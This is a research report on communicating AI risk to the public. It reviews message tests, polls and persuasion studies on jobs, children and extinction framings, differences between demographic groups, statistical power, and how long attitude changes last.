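Writing made both risks feel closer, but it clearly raised policy support only for satellite security. The small gain for science funding came mainly from people who knew little about the subject. In that group, support was 0.32 standard deviations higher among those who wrote than among those who read the expert's story, while writing and reading had nearly the same effect on better-informed people. Making a risk feel close seems to help most when people have not yet formed an opinion. Ashkinaze and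 colleagues measured opinions straight after the writing, so the effects might have faded later.

Of the 78 substantive criticisms of the satellite stories, 29 were that the events were implausible, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others said they had been so absorbed in their own delayed appointment that they lost sight of science funding as a political question. A vivid extinction story about a family's last day could also seem far-fetched, and even readers who believed it might not learn which law would help.

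Extinction can also feel personal without any special technique. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother who had just dropped her children at school when she read warnings from AI insiders on her phone and stopped abruptly in the street. We can't tell from one story how common this reaction is, but it shows that the themes in the message test overlap. A danger to everyone is also a danger to one's children, so a campaigner doesn't have to choose between the two themes.

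### Did three years of warnings fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the lack of any mass response to the warnings that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI in particular, 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

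Trippenbach and colleagues also cite several polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differed, but people seem about as likely to express concern about loss of control as about jobs when they don't have to choose between the two. The gap in the figures above appears when they have to choose, so it doesn't show that people worry less about loss of control.

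Search data seem to support Trippenbach and colleagues more strongly. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but they remained few, and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose as the news covered Adam Raine's suicide. The researchers admit that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting action. That caveat applies to both the 2023 peak and the 2025 rise.

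In September 2026, a warning about extinction reached a mass audience when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, his post received more than 170 million views, and CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him.

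The public reaction went beyond views. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, describes two parents approaching a congressman at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. Visits to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit that normally depends on grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000.

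Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" existential risk. The reaction to Coxon makes that very unlikely. Their more modest claim, that warnings about extinction had not mobilised people by 2025, was correct. According to Understanding AI, other employees resigned with similar warnings in 2024 and February 2026 but drew far less reaction.

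Nobody knows why Coxon's warning succeeded. The Hugging Face hack had made the danger more concrete a few weeks earlier. People were also already angry about data centres and afraid for their jobs, so complaints about present harms may have prepared the audience for a warning about extinction. If so, both kinds of message contributed to its success.

AI also ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to the data analyst David Shor, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. It ranked that low even though Shor found that its importance had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year.

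### Starting from everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already care about and use them to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They expect this to work because some safeguards apply to both. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require companies to test chatbots before release, allow independent audits and accept legal liability for harm. Regulators could then use the same powers and staff to deal with more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this with the environmental movement, which brought together separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

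Trippenbach and colleagues warn that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban, which would satisfy the public without giving regulators wider powers. They also warn that companies might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They therefore say that campaigners must deliberately connect each harm to the need for broader rules and keep pushing after the first success.

Whether a law addresses both present harms and extinction risk depends on its details. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't show whether a system could escape its developer's control. An audit requirement might cover both, but only if legislators write it that way, and those who have heard only about harms to children have little reason to.

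### Saying plainly that the risk is extinction

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, which accompanies the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares rejects the strategy of talking about more familiar harms instead. His first objection concerns honesty. He argues that people are good at noticing when someone's stated reason is not the real one, and that arguments a speaker privately considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong. He adds that the indirect approach is probably unnecessary, that the remedies for deepfakes or job losses would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the largest one.

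The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar case in its 2024 communications strategy. It aims to persuade major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it believes policymakers will do this only if they understand that everyone will die otherwise. It noted that many other organisations already offered a more diplomatic message, leaving room for a blunter one. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings as a result.

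Soares's evidence comes mostly from conversations with policymakers and people he asked to endorse the book. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner at which people worried about AI raised only the possibility of it helping Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised the book strongly. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials declined to comment publicly, and that some who praised the book in private would not endorse it.

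Soares also acknowledges that such evidence is hard to interpret. The governor vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, after the legislature passed it. One of its drafters thought a milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the bill was already too mild to make sense as a response to the risk of extinction, and that politicians therefore took it for an attempt to protect big companies from competition. He concedes that both of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

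He argues for plain speaking, not alarmist language. He says he is criticising timid content, not a mild tone, and that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. An academic article that names extinction and calmly explains the arguments would meet his standard, but an emotional appeal about deepfakes from someone who mainly fears extinction would not.

The argument from honesty is strongest against people who hide their main concern. A union organiser who warns about jobs because she is worried about jobs hides nothing, and nor do Trippenbach and colleagues, who have published their reasoning. But parents who join a campaign about chatbots might feel used if they later learned that the organisers' main aim had always been to prevent extinction. Honesty also limits what Soares's side can say. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction should say so, and would mislead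 people by telling them that everyone will die.

### Not building a movement at all

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before Soares and Yudkowsky's book in September 2025, that a mass movement would probably do more harm than good. Movements hold together by demanding something specific, such as Britain's exit from the European Union, and struggle to change their demands, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement formed a few years earlier to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already have been out of date.

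A movement would also struggle to see whether it was succeeding, because nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leicht expects that a movement without such a measure would drift towards more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies or fears about the environment.

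Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks public opposition influenced them partly because it looked spontaneous. If wealthy donors visibly organised such opposition, politicians could dismiss it, even the genuine part. Protesters' mistakes could also damage the reputation of experts who work quietly with governments. Research on other movements suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if people see them as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that people would see them that way here, because the two often share funders.

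Instead, Leicht favours separate groups with narrow interests, such as artists concerned about copyright or workers concerned about their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht's essay approvingly because they also oppose a movement devoted only to AI safety. But they want everyday concerns to add up to broad public pressure, which Leicht thinks would escape its organisers' control. MIRI is closer to Leicht on this than its blunt language suggests. Its main audience is policymakers, and in 2024 it said it was not investing in protests or grass-roots advocacy.

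Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The reaction to Coxon gives this view some support, because lawmakers began asking questions when their constituents did. But the House soon began a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI wrote that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year.

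Message tests alone cannot settle this dispute, because much of it is about which policies would be enough. A campaign about chatbots and children might lead to independent testing and audits, but it almost certainly would not lead to the worldwide halt that MIRI believes is necessary. Leicht's caution makes most sense if nobody yet knows which policies would work.

Researchers could test some of the disagreement, though. They could check whether people who first read about job losses become more willing to support rules against loss of control, and how people react when they learn that a campaign about one danger is partly about another.

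Experience with pandemics gives reason to doubt that either kind of message is enough to produce preventive laws. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* regards warnings of extinction from AI as sincere but wrong and counterproductive. It describes a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank that warned a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only one or two dollars per person a year. COVID-19 then made the danger concrete for everyone, and governments still provided only a fraction of the money needed.

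## Which groups respond to which message?

Campaigners who have to choose between jobs, children and extinction as a subject also have to choose an audience. They need to know two things that people often confuse, which are how worried each group already is about AI and how much a message changes each group's views.

Suppose that women who read nothing rate their worry about AI at 6.0 out of 10 on average, and women who read a warning rate it at 6.3. For men the figures are 5.0 and 5.5. Women are more worried in both cases, but the warning has a bigger effect on men, raising their average by 0.5 rather than 0.3. An ordinary poll can measure the baseline difference between women and men (6.0 versus 5.0), but measuring the difference in the warning's effect takes an experiment with enough men and women in each condition.

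Researchers mostly know what particular groups already think about AI. Only a few small studies have measured how messages affect each group, so the best guide is research on other political issues, where messages tend to shift most groups' views by similar amounts.

### Women and men

In several surveys, women see more risk in AI than men do. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 members of the online panel Mechanical Turk to rate the risk of relying on AI from 0 to 100. Women's ratings were about 7 points higher than men's for AI in general and 10 points higher for driverless cars, after allowing for age, income, education and conservatism. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted in March, women aged 18 to 49 had a net view of AI of −41, meaning negative opinions outnumbered positive ones by 41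 percentage points, while men over 50 had a net view of +2.

Women's greater worry about AI may have little to do with losing control of it. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up 57 per cent of the people who named harm to mental health or creativity as a risk, and just over 55 per cent of those who named terrorism, but only 51 per cent of the 1,400 people who named loss of human agency.

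Roniger found that women in the experiment were more likely than men to support a six-month pause on some AI development. This is another baseline difference, and it doesn't show that the frightening article changed women's views more than men's.

Georgiadis's surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory measured people's estimates of the chance of extinction before and after they saw a news item about AI. Women's estimates rose by 4.3 percentage points more than men's (p < 0.01). The average rise was 6.8 points, so if half the participants were women, their estimates rose by about 9 points and men's by a little under 5. Georgiadis had no comparison group, so women may just have been more willing to revise a first guess when asked the same question again.

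*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed their views. Women picked messages about children more often than other respondents did. People without children also ranked this theme second of six, so a campaign about children can appeal to more than mothers.

### Age and education

The results for age are less consistent. Voters aged 18 to 34 had the most negative view of AI in the NBC poll, at −44, but older people were more likely to support a pause in Roniger's experiment. The questions differ, and someone can dislike AI without wanting to stop it. Young people may also dislike AI mainly because they worry about jobs. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 60 per cent of students worried that they would struggle to find a job in a world with AI.

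In the message test, people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them have retired. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that they are thinking of their grandchildren. The youngest respondents did not pick the messages about jobs more than others did. People aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 were more drawn than others to messages about mental health.

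Extinction ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds, higher than in most other groups. This is weak evidence that young people are especially receptive to warnings about extinction. The age group makes up about an eighth of American adults, so its ranking probably rests on some 130 people, and the theme could have dropped a place if a few of them had chosen differently.

Education seems to matter in opposite ways for worry about AI and for persuasion, but the evidence is thin. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. About one in five voters with a college degree was fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, or said it already had, compared with 29 per cent of voters overall. In Georgiadis's surveys, participants with a bachelor's degree raised their estimates of extinction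 risk by 3.0 points more than the others (p < 0.05). The others included people with more education as well as people with less, so this does not show that persuasion rises with education.

### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans and Democrats in the United States see similar levels of risk in AI. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 84.2 per cent of Republicans, 85.2 per cent of Democrats and 86.8 per cent of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky to society.

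*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Republicans and Democrats expected fairly similar effects from AI, but Republicans were consistently less willing to regulate it. The gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported regulation. Roniger describes a similar pattern among the public, with Republicans perceiving more risk but supporting regulation less. More alarming messages may do little to persuade people who already accept the danger but oppose regulation. They may need better reasons to think that a law would work.

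Even on regulation, Democrats and Republicans differ less than party politics might suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Toscano and Stone ran an experiment in which they told each respondent about one candidate for Congress, choosing the candidate's party and position on AI at random. The candidate might favour making AI companies liable for harming children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power stations that supply data centres. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who supported liability. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed them,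 so "Republicans" can be too broad a category for planning a message.

Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Graham and Coppock found this kind of question misleading, and Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating the answers with caution. They wrote the study for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Random assignment still makes the comparison between positions informative, but the answers are probably a better guide to which policies people like than to how many votes would change.

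In the message test, Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the main groups to favour messages about weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a concern with security. Toscano and Stone's figures fit this loosely. Nationally, 70 per cent of voters wanted companies to face major fines if their AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 per cent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support for these fines tended to be higher in the five Republican states they studied.

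### People who already know the arguments

The clearest difference in effect comes from the Harvard talk of March 2026. Kestin and Soares asked the audience how much they had heard or read about the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence, then compared their estimates of the risk before and after the event. The table omits one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
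|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who were more familiar with the topic tended to change their estimates less (the rank correlation was −0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1). The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference appeared during the event. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

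Among the AI experts in Field's survey, those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned at baseline. The Harvard results suggest that people who already know the arguments have less to learn from another talk, so Field's data alone could mislead a campaigner into thinking that knowing the arguments makes people easier to persuade.

That explanation is plausible, and the As-If Machine experiment on science funding supports it, because most of the gain came from people who knew little about the subject. But only 15 people at the Harvard event were near-newcomers, and Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only afterward. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have underestimated how much they had known before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

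If the pattern is real, a talk like Soares's may now move an audience less, because warnings about AI have reached far more people since the spring of 2026 and there are probably fewer newcomers left.

### Countries

Nearly all the experiments took place in the United States. Georgiadis surveyed Dutch residents and Americans and checked whether the country made a difference. The study's summary reports differences by sex and education but none by country, though a sample of 500 people could easily have missed one. Ward and colleagues included people from the United Kingdom and Australia in their test of stories and statistics.

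The Seismic Foundation's survey covered four European countries as well as the United States, but it measured existing attitudes, not responses to messages. Women and people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average, and only 31 per cent of people were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues also contrast American fears about work with European optimism, citing one poll in which 71 per cent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and another in which more than 60 per cent of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively. They note that European workers generally have stronger legal protection. But the polls' questions differed, and a person could hold both views.

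The ranking that put jobs first and extinction last comes only from Americans. Nobody has repeated it in Germany or Poland, let alone in India or Nigeria, where many people have never done the office work that a message about losing an office job would describe. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mostly from richer democracies and that researchers need to test their conclusions in the Global South.

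### Why small studies rarely settle these questions

An experiment big enough to test a message is usually far too small to compare its effect on two groups. Researchers normally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate.

Roniger's experiment had 1,200 people in four arms, as researchers call the randomly assigned groups, so each arm had about 300. For a comparison between two arms, the smallest detectable effect is

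2.8 × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations.

To find out whether a message affects women and men differently, researchers have to divide each arm by sex, which leaves about 150 of each. They calculate the effect among women, then the effect among men, and subtract one from the other. Four averages now contribute random error, so the smallest detectable difference is

2.8 × √(4/150) ≈ 0.46 standard deviations.

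The smallest difference between women and men that the experiment could reliably detect was about 0.46, twice the smallest effect it could detect for everyone together. If a warning raised worry by 0.2 on average, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the sexes only if the effects were at least as far apart as 0.43 on women and −0.03 on men. It would usually miss the difference if the message worked twice as well on women as on men (0.27 and 0.13). Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 25,000 people.

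Small studies can also produce differences between groups that aren't real. For example, a message might have an estimated effect of 0.25 among women and 0.20 among men in an experiment of Roniger's size. Each estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.23, so only the effect among women would be statistically significant. A careless writer would report that the message works on women but not on men, even though the two estimates are almost the same.

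The risk of false findings also rises with the number of comparisons. A researcher who looks at five characteristics and four outcomes makes 20 comparisons. If there were no real differences at all, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Georgiadis examined five characteristics: age, sex, education, country and field of work. A common correction for multiple tests divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. The result for sex meets that threshold, but the result for education may not, so the education finding needs to be tested again.

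Statistically significant differences in small studies are also likely to be exaggerated. If the true difference between women and men were 0.1, it would reach significance in an experiment like Roniger's only if chance inflated the estimate to at least 0.32.

### Do different groups move in parallel?

The political scientist Alexander Coppock tried to get around this problem by examining many experiments on many issues. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), he argues that people with different starting views usually move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they receive the same information. On a graph, the opinions of two such groups would form roughly parallel lines.

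One of these experiments used a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax, under which everyone earning above $50,000 would pay the same percentage. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read it or to read nothing, then asked for their view of the tax on a seven-point scale. Among those who read nothing, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats by more than a point in an online sample of 860 people and by about 2.5 points in a sample of 518 policy professionals.

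| Sample | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online panel | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

Democrats moved towards a Republican's proposal, which supports the claim that groups move in the same direction. The claim that they move by similar amounts looks weaker here, because Republicans moved about twice as far in both samples. In the online panel the gap is 0.59, with a margin of error of about ±0.49, so it is probably real. Coppock concedes that effects are not identical for everyone, but thinks such differences rarely matter in politics.

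In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was similar for supporters of different parties.

Other political scientists accept much of this but doubt how far it applies outside experiments. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), John Sides points out that when both parties move in the same direction but one moves two or three times as far, the gap between them can shrink or grow. Diana Mutz adds that information may be new to some people and familiar to others, which fits the Harvard results.

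Sides also asks how often people encounter an argument without a cue about which side supports it. Coppock excludes such cues from the theory because they can push groups in opposite directions. For instance, learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less.

Over the long term, groups' opinions have moved together on some issues and apart on others. In an earlier draft of the book, Coppock shows that support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 groups that pollsters tracked, by 2.1 points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. But the parties held almost identical views on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved apart since. Coppock notes that people may have switched parties to match their views, rather than the reverse. In the discussion with critics, Andrew Little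 suggests that the two sides may have heard different arguments.

### Is it worth tailoring the message?

If groups respond to the same message by similar amounts, campaigners gain less from writing a separate version for each group. Castelo and Ward tested tailoring directly, though their messages promoted AI in health care rather than warning about AI. Earlier research had suggested that conservatives respond better to arguments about purity, loyalty and authority, and liberals to arguments about fairness and care.

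Some participants read a purity argument, that AI would reduce the number of infected and diseased people. Others read that it would give people fairer access to treatment. Conservatives supported AI about equally after either text, with average scores of 6.76 and 6.51. Liberals supported it less after the purity text (7.07) than after the fairness text (7.90). The first test included only about 54 conservatives, so Castelo and Ward repeated it with 188, adding appeals to tradition and patriotic duty. The texts aimed at conservatives and liberals again did about equally well, at 6.23 and 6.26. Tailoring the argument did not increase conservatives' support, and in a public campaign liberals would have seen it too, which could have lowered theirs.

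The result fits what Engagious found in focus groups, where one script worked with both men and women. Neither study shows that tailoring always fails. A message can still be more relevant to some people than others. For example, a parent is probably more likely to stop and read a message about children.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend choosing audiences by attitude. The Seismic Foundation used 15 questions to sort the roughly 10,000 people in its five-country survey into 20 groups, and the researchers pick out two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are politically active people who use AI a lot and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are slightly older and better off, worry more about society than about themselves, and often sign petitions. Sixty per cent of World Guardians think there is too little regulation of AI.

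Trippenbach and colleagues call these groups the easiest to mobilise, but their survey shows only that these people are already worried and politically active. The researchers tested messages four months later on a separate American sample, and broke down the results by demographic group instead of by these attitudes. Nobody has tested whether a warning affects World Guardians more than other people. They may still be good people to approach, since they already vote and sign petitions, but a campaign aimed at them would mostly activate existing supporters.

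People who worry about AI aren't necessarily ready to act. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only about 2 per cent thought so and also named AI as one of their top two issues. More evidence of danger may do little for the other 25 per cent of voters, who already think extinction is likely but need a reason to put AI ahead of other problems.

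Baselines also matter when a campaign wants a majority. A message that adds 5 points to support for a law in every group might take one group from 30 to 35 per cent and another from 48 to 53. Only the second group would then have a majority for the law, which gives its representative more reason to listen.

Keeping party labels off a warning may matter more than tailoring it to each group. In the NBC poll, 33 per cent of voters said neither party was good at dealing with AI and 24 per cent saw no difference between them, so a lot of voters don't yet have a party position to follow. If one party made alarm about AI its cause, a warning could start to sound partisan, and Republicans and Democrats might no longer respond to it in the same direction.

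## Does the change in attitude last?

Campaigners usually want people to support a law or a candidate months after reading a warning. Nearly all experiments on AI warnings recorded opinions within minutes of the message, and none on the general public seems to have surveyed the same people again days or weeks later. So it is unknown whether the effect of a frightening warning about AI lasts longer than that of a measured one.

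Research on other subjects, mostly politics, suggests that about half of a change in attitude may disappear within a couple of weeks, and that more of it lasts when people have thought the argument through. Polls show how American opinion changed between 2023 and late 2026, as warnings about extinction became common, but they cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of other news.

### How quickly persuasion fades

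Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested five newspaper opinion articles, including Rand Paul's flat-tax article, on about 3,500 members of an online panel and about 2,000 professionals, such as journalists and congressional staff. Immediately afterwards, readers were about half a point closer to the writer's view than the control group on a seven-point scale. Roughly half of that difference remained after ten days, and it had shrunk little further after a month.

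The effects of television advertisements seem to fade faster. Seth Hill, James Lo, Lynn Vavreck and John Zaller (2013) compared records of which advertisements ran in each area during the 2000 presidential campaign with a large survey that interviewed new people every day. Most of an advertisement's effect was gone within days, though some lasted at least six weeks. Advertisements in the 2006 elections for lower offices had a larger effect at first, but it faded faster and more completely.

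Campaigns choose where to advertise, so comparing places with more and less advertising is less reliable than running an experiment. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by working with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, which let them randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different parts of the state. The advertisements raised Perry's support considerably in the week they ran, but a week or two later there was no sign of the effect.

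Hill and colleagues think people form opinions in two ways. Some put an answer together from whatever comes to mind when a pollster calls, so an advertisement affects them only while they remember it. Others adjust their overall view of a candidate as they watch, and keep that view after they have forgotten the advertisement. Similarly, one reader of a warning about AI might worry only until the next day's news, while another might remain a little more suspicious of AI companies without remembering why.

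Conversations have produced longer-lasting changes. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a three-round conversation with an AI system that answered those reasons with evidence, while the rest talked to it about an unrelated subject. Conversations about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was about as large two months later.

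That result may not carry over to warnings about extinction. There is plenty of evidence against most conspiracy theories, so a conversation can show people facts they did not know, but nobody can produce comparable facts about a catastrophe that has not happened. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the effect faded more when AI systems argued with British adults about political issues, with 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remaining a month later.

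### Thinking an argument through

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, is one explanation for why some changes in attitude last longer than others. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message and relating it to what one already knows. People want their opinions to be correct, but they lack the time and interest to examine every argument.

When people care about a subject and are able to think about it, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They weigh the arguments and base their new attitude on their own thoughts for and against. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's reputation or their own mood. Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, survive counterarguments better and have more influence on what people do.

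A 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman shows how the two routes differ. Students heard a proposal to make all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some believed the exam would start the following year, and others in ten years, after they had left. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

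Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) tested whether the resulting attitudes last. They showed a television advertisement for an answering machine to people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. Both groups liked the product about equally right afterwards, but two days later those who enjoy thinking had kept more of their favourable opinion. Two days is a short time, and other evidence for the model is mixed. In 2016, many laboratories repeated an experiment that had supported it and did not find that people who enjoy thinking were more sensitive to the quality of an argument. Petty and two colleagues later found the effect with revised materials.

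Under the elaboration likelihood model, academic warnings seem more likely to produce lasting changes in attitude because they contain arguments, but only if people weigh those arguments. A busy reader may treat the words "many AI researchers" as a cue to agree and not consider the arguments at all. The Center for AI Safety's statement relies almost entirely on a cue of this kind, its list of signatories. Petty and Cacioppo would expect concern based on those names to fade unless something prompts people to look into the reasons.

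An alarmist warning could work better than its style suggests. A claim that AI will kill the reader within ten years concerns the reader's own life, as the exam that started the following year did, so it might make people think harder. The effect then depends on the arguments they find. The short alarmist warning invented earlier in this report contains only assertions, so careful readers might come up with more objections than reasons to believe it. A long, frightening essay with real arguments could have a lasting effect, perhaps more than a dry summary that few people finish.

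### When people forget who said it

Messages sometimes gain influence over time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists working for the US Army showed soldiers a film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the gap between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was wider after nine weeks than after five days. This is called the sleeper effect.

Hovland and Weiss had students read articles attributed to sources such as Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda. Immediately after reading, the net share of students who had moved towards the article's view was about 23 per cent when they trusted the source and 7 per cent when they did not. Four weeks later, both figures were about 12 to 14 per cent. The students seemed to have stopped associating the content with its source, which reduced the influence of articles from trusted sources and increased that of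 articles from distrusted ones.

The sleeper effect is hard to produce. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald (1974) repeatedly failed to find it and asked whether psychologists should abandon the idea. Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and others (1988) later showed that it appears fairly reliably if people learn that the source is untrustworthy only after they have taken in the message, probably because doubt about the source fades from memory faster than the content does. People who distrust a speaker from the start tend to argue with the message as they hear it, so it is unlikely to persuade them later.

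G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) reached a similar conclusion after combining the available experiments. They also found that the effect requires a strong message and is more likely in people who were able and motivated to think about that message.

In a poll that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico in September 2026, 26 per cent of Americans thought that AI leaders' warnings of existential risk were a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Some of them might be subject to the effect, because they may remember the warning longer than their suspicion of the person who gave it. But anyone who already suspected the companies would probably have dismissed the warning at once, as would anyone who thought the claim itself absurd. Engagious's first focus groups dismissed warnings partly because the claims sounded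 like conjecture, and forgetting the speaker would not change that.

The same process could weaken an academic warning that depends on famous names. If readers remember the claim but forget that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, they lose part of their reason for believing it. Readers who can repeat the argument themselves don't need to remember who made it.

### How much of a warning's effect might remain

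Georgiadis's surveys, in which the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 6.8 points from 13.5 per cent, give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Georgiadis cites an assumption that about half of such a change persists, which would leave an estimate of

13.5 + (0.5 × 6.8) = 16.9 per cent.

If about half of the immediate effect lasted, the rise would be 3.4 points. If 36 per cent lasted, the lower of Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, it would be 2.4 points. If the effect of the news items faded as quickly as that of Perry's advertisements, the rise would soon be close to zero. If the immediate effect were closer to the 1.3 points in AI Impacts' poll, half of it would be less than one point, which would be barely noticeable.

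People rarely hear only one warning, though. Suppose that someone sees a similar item every month, that each one adds 6.8 points, and that half of the accumulated rise disappears before the next. The rise is 6.8 points after the first item, 10.2 after the second and 11.9 after the third, and it approaches

6.8 / (1 − 0.5) = 13.6 points.

In this version, concern stays higher only while the warnings continue. If they stopped, less than a point of the rise would remain after four months.

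Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's results suggest instead that about half of the effect disappears quickly and the rest stays. If every monthly item permanently added 3.4 points, a year of them would raise the average estimate by about 41 points, from 13.5 to over 54 per cent. That is hard to believe, partly because people probably learn less from an argument each time they hear it, as the Harvard results suggest.

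### What the polls show since 2023

Polls could show whether concern has built up, but only if pollsters keep asking the same question. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys record opinion at one moment.

The polling firm YouGov has the longest series of surveys on human extinction from AI. On 3 April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned, then and in later surveys.

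| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 39% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

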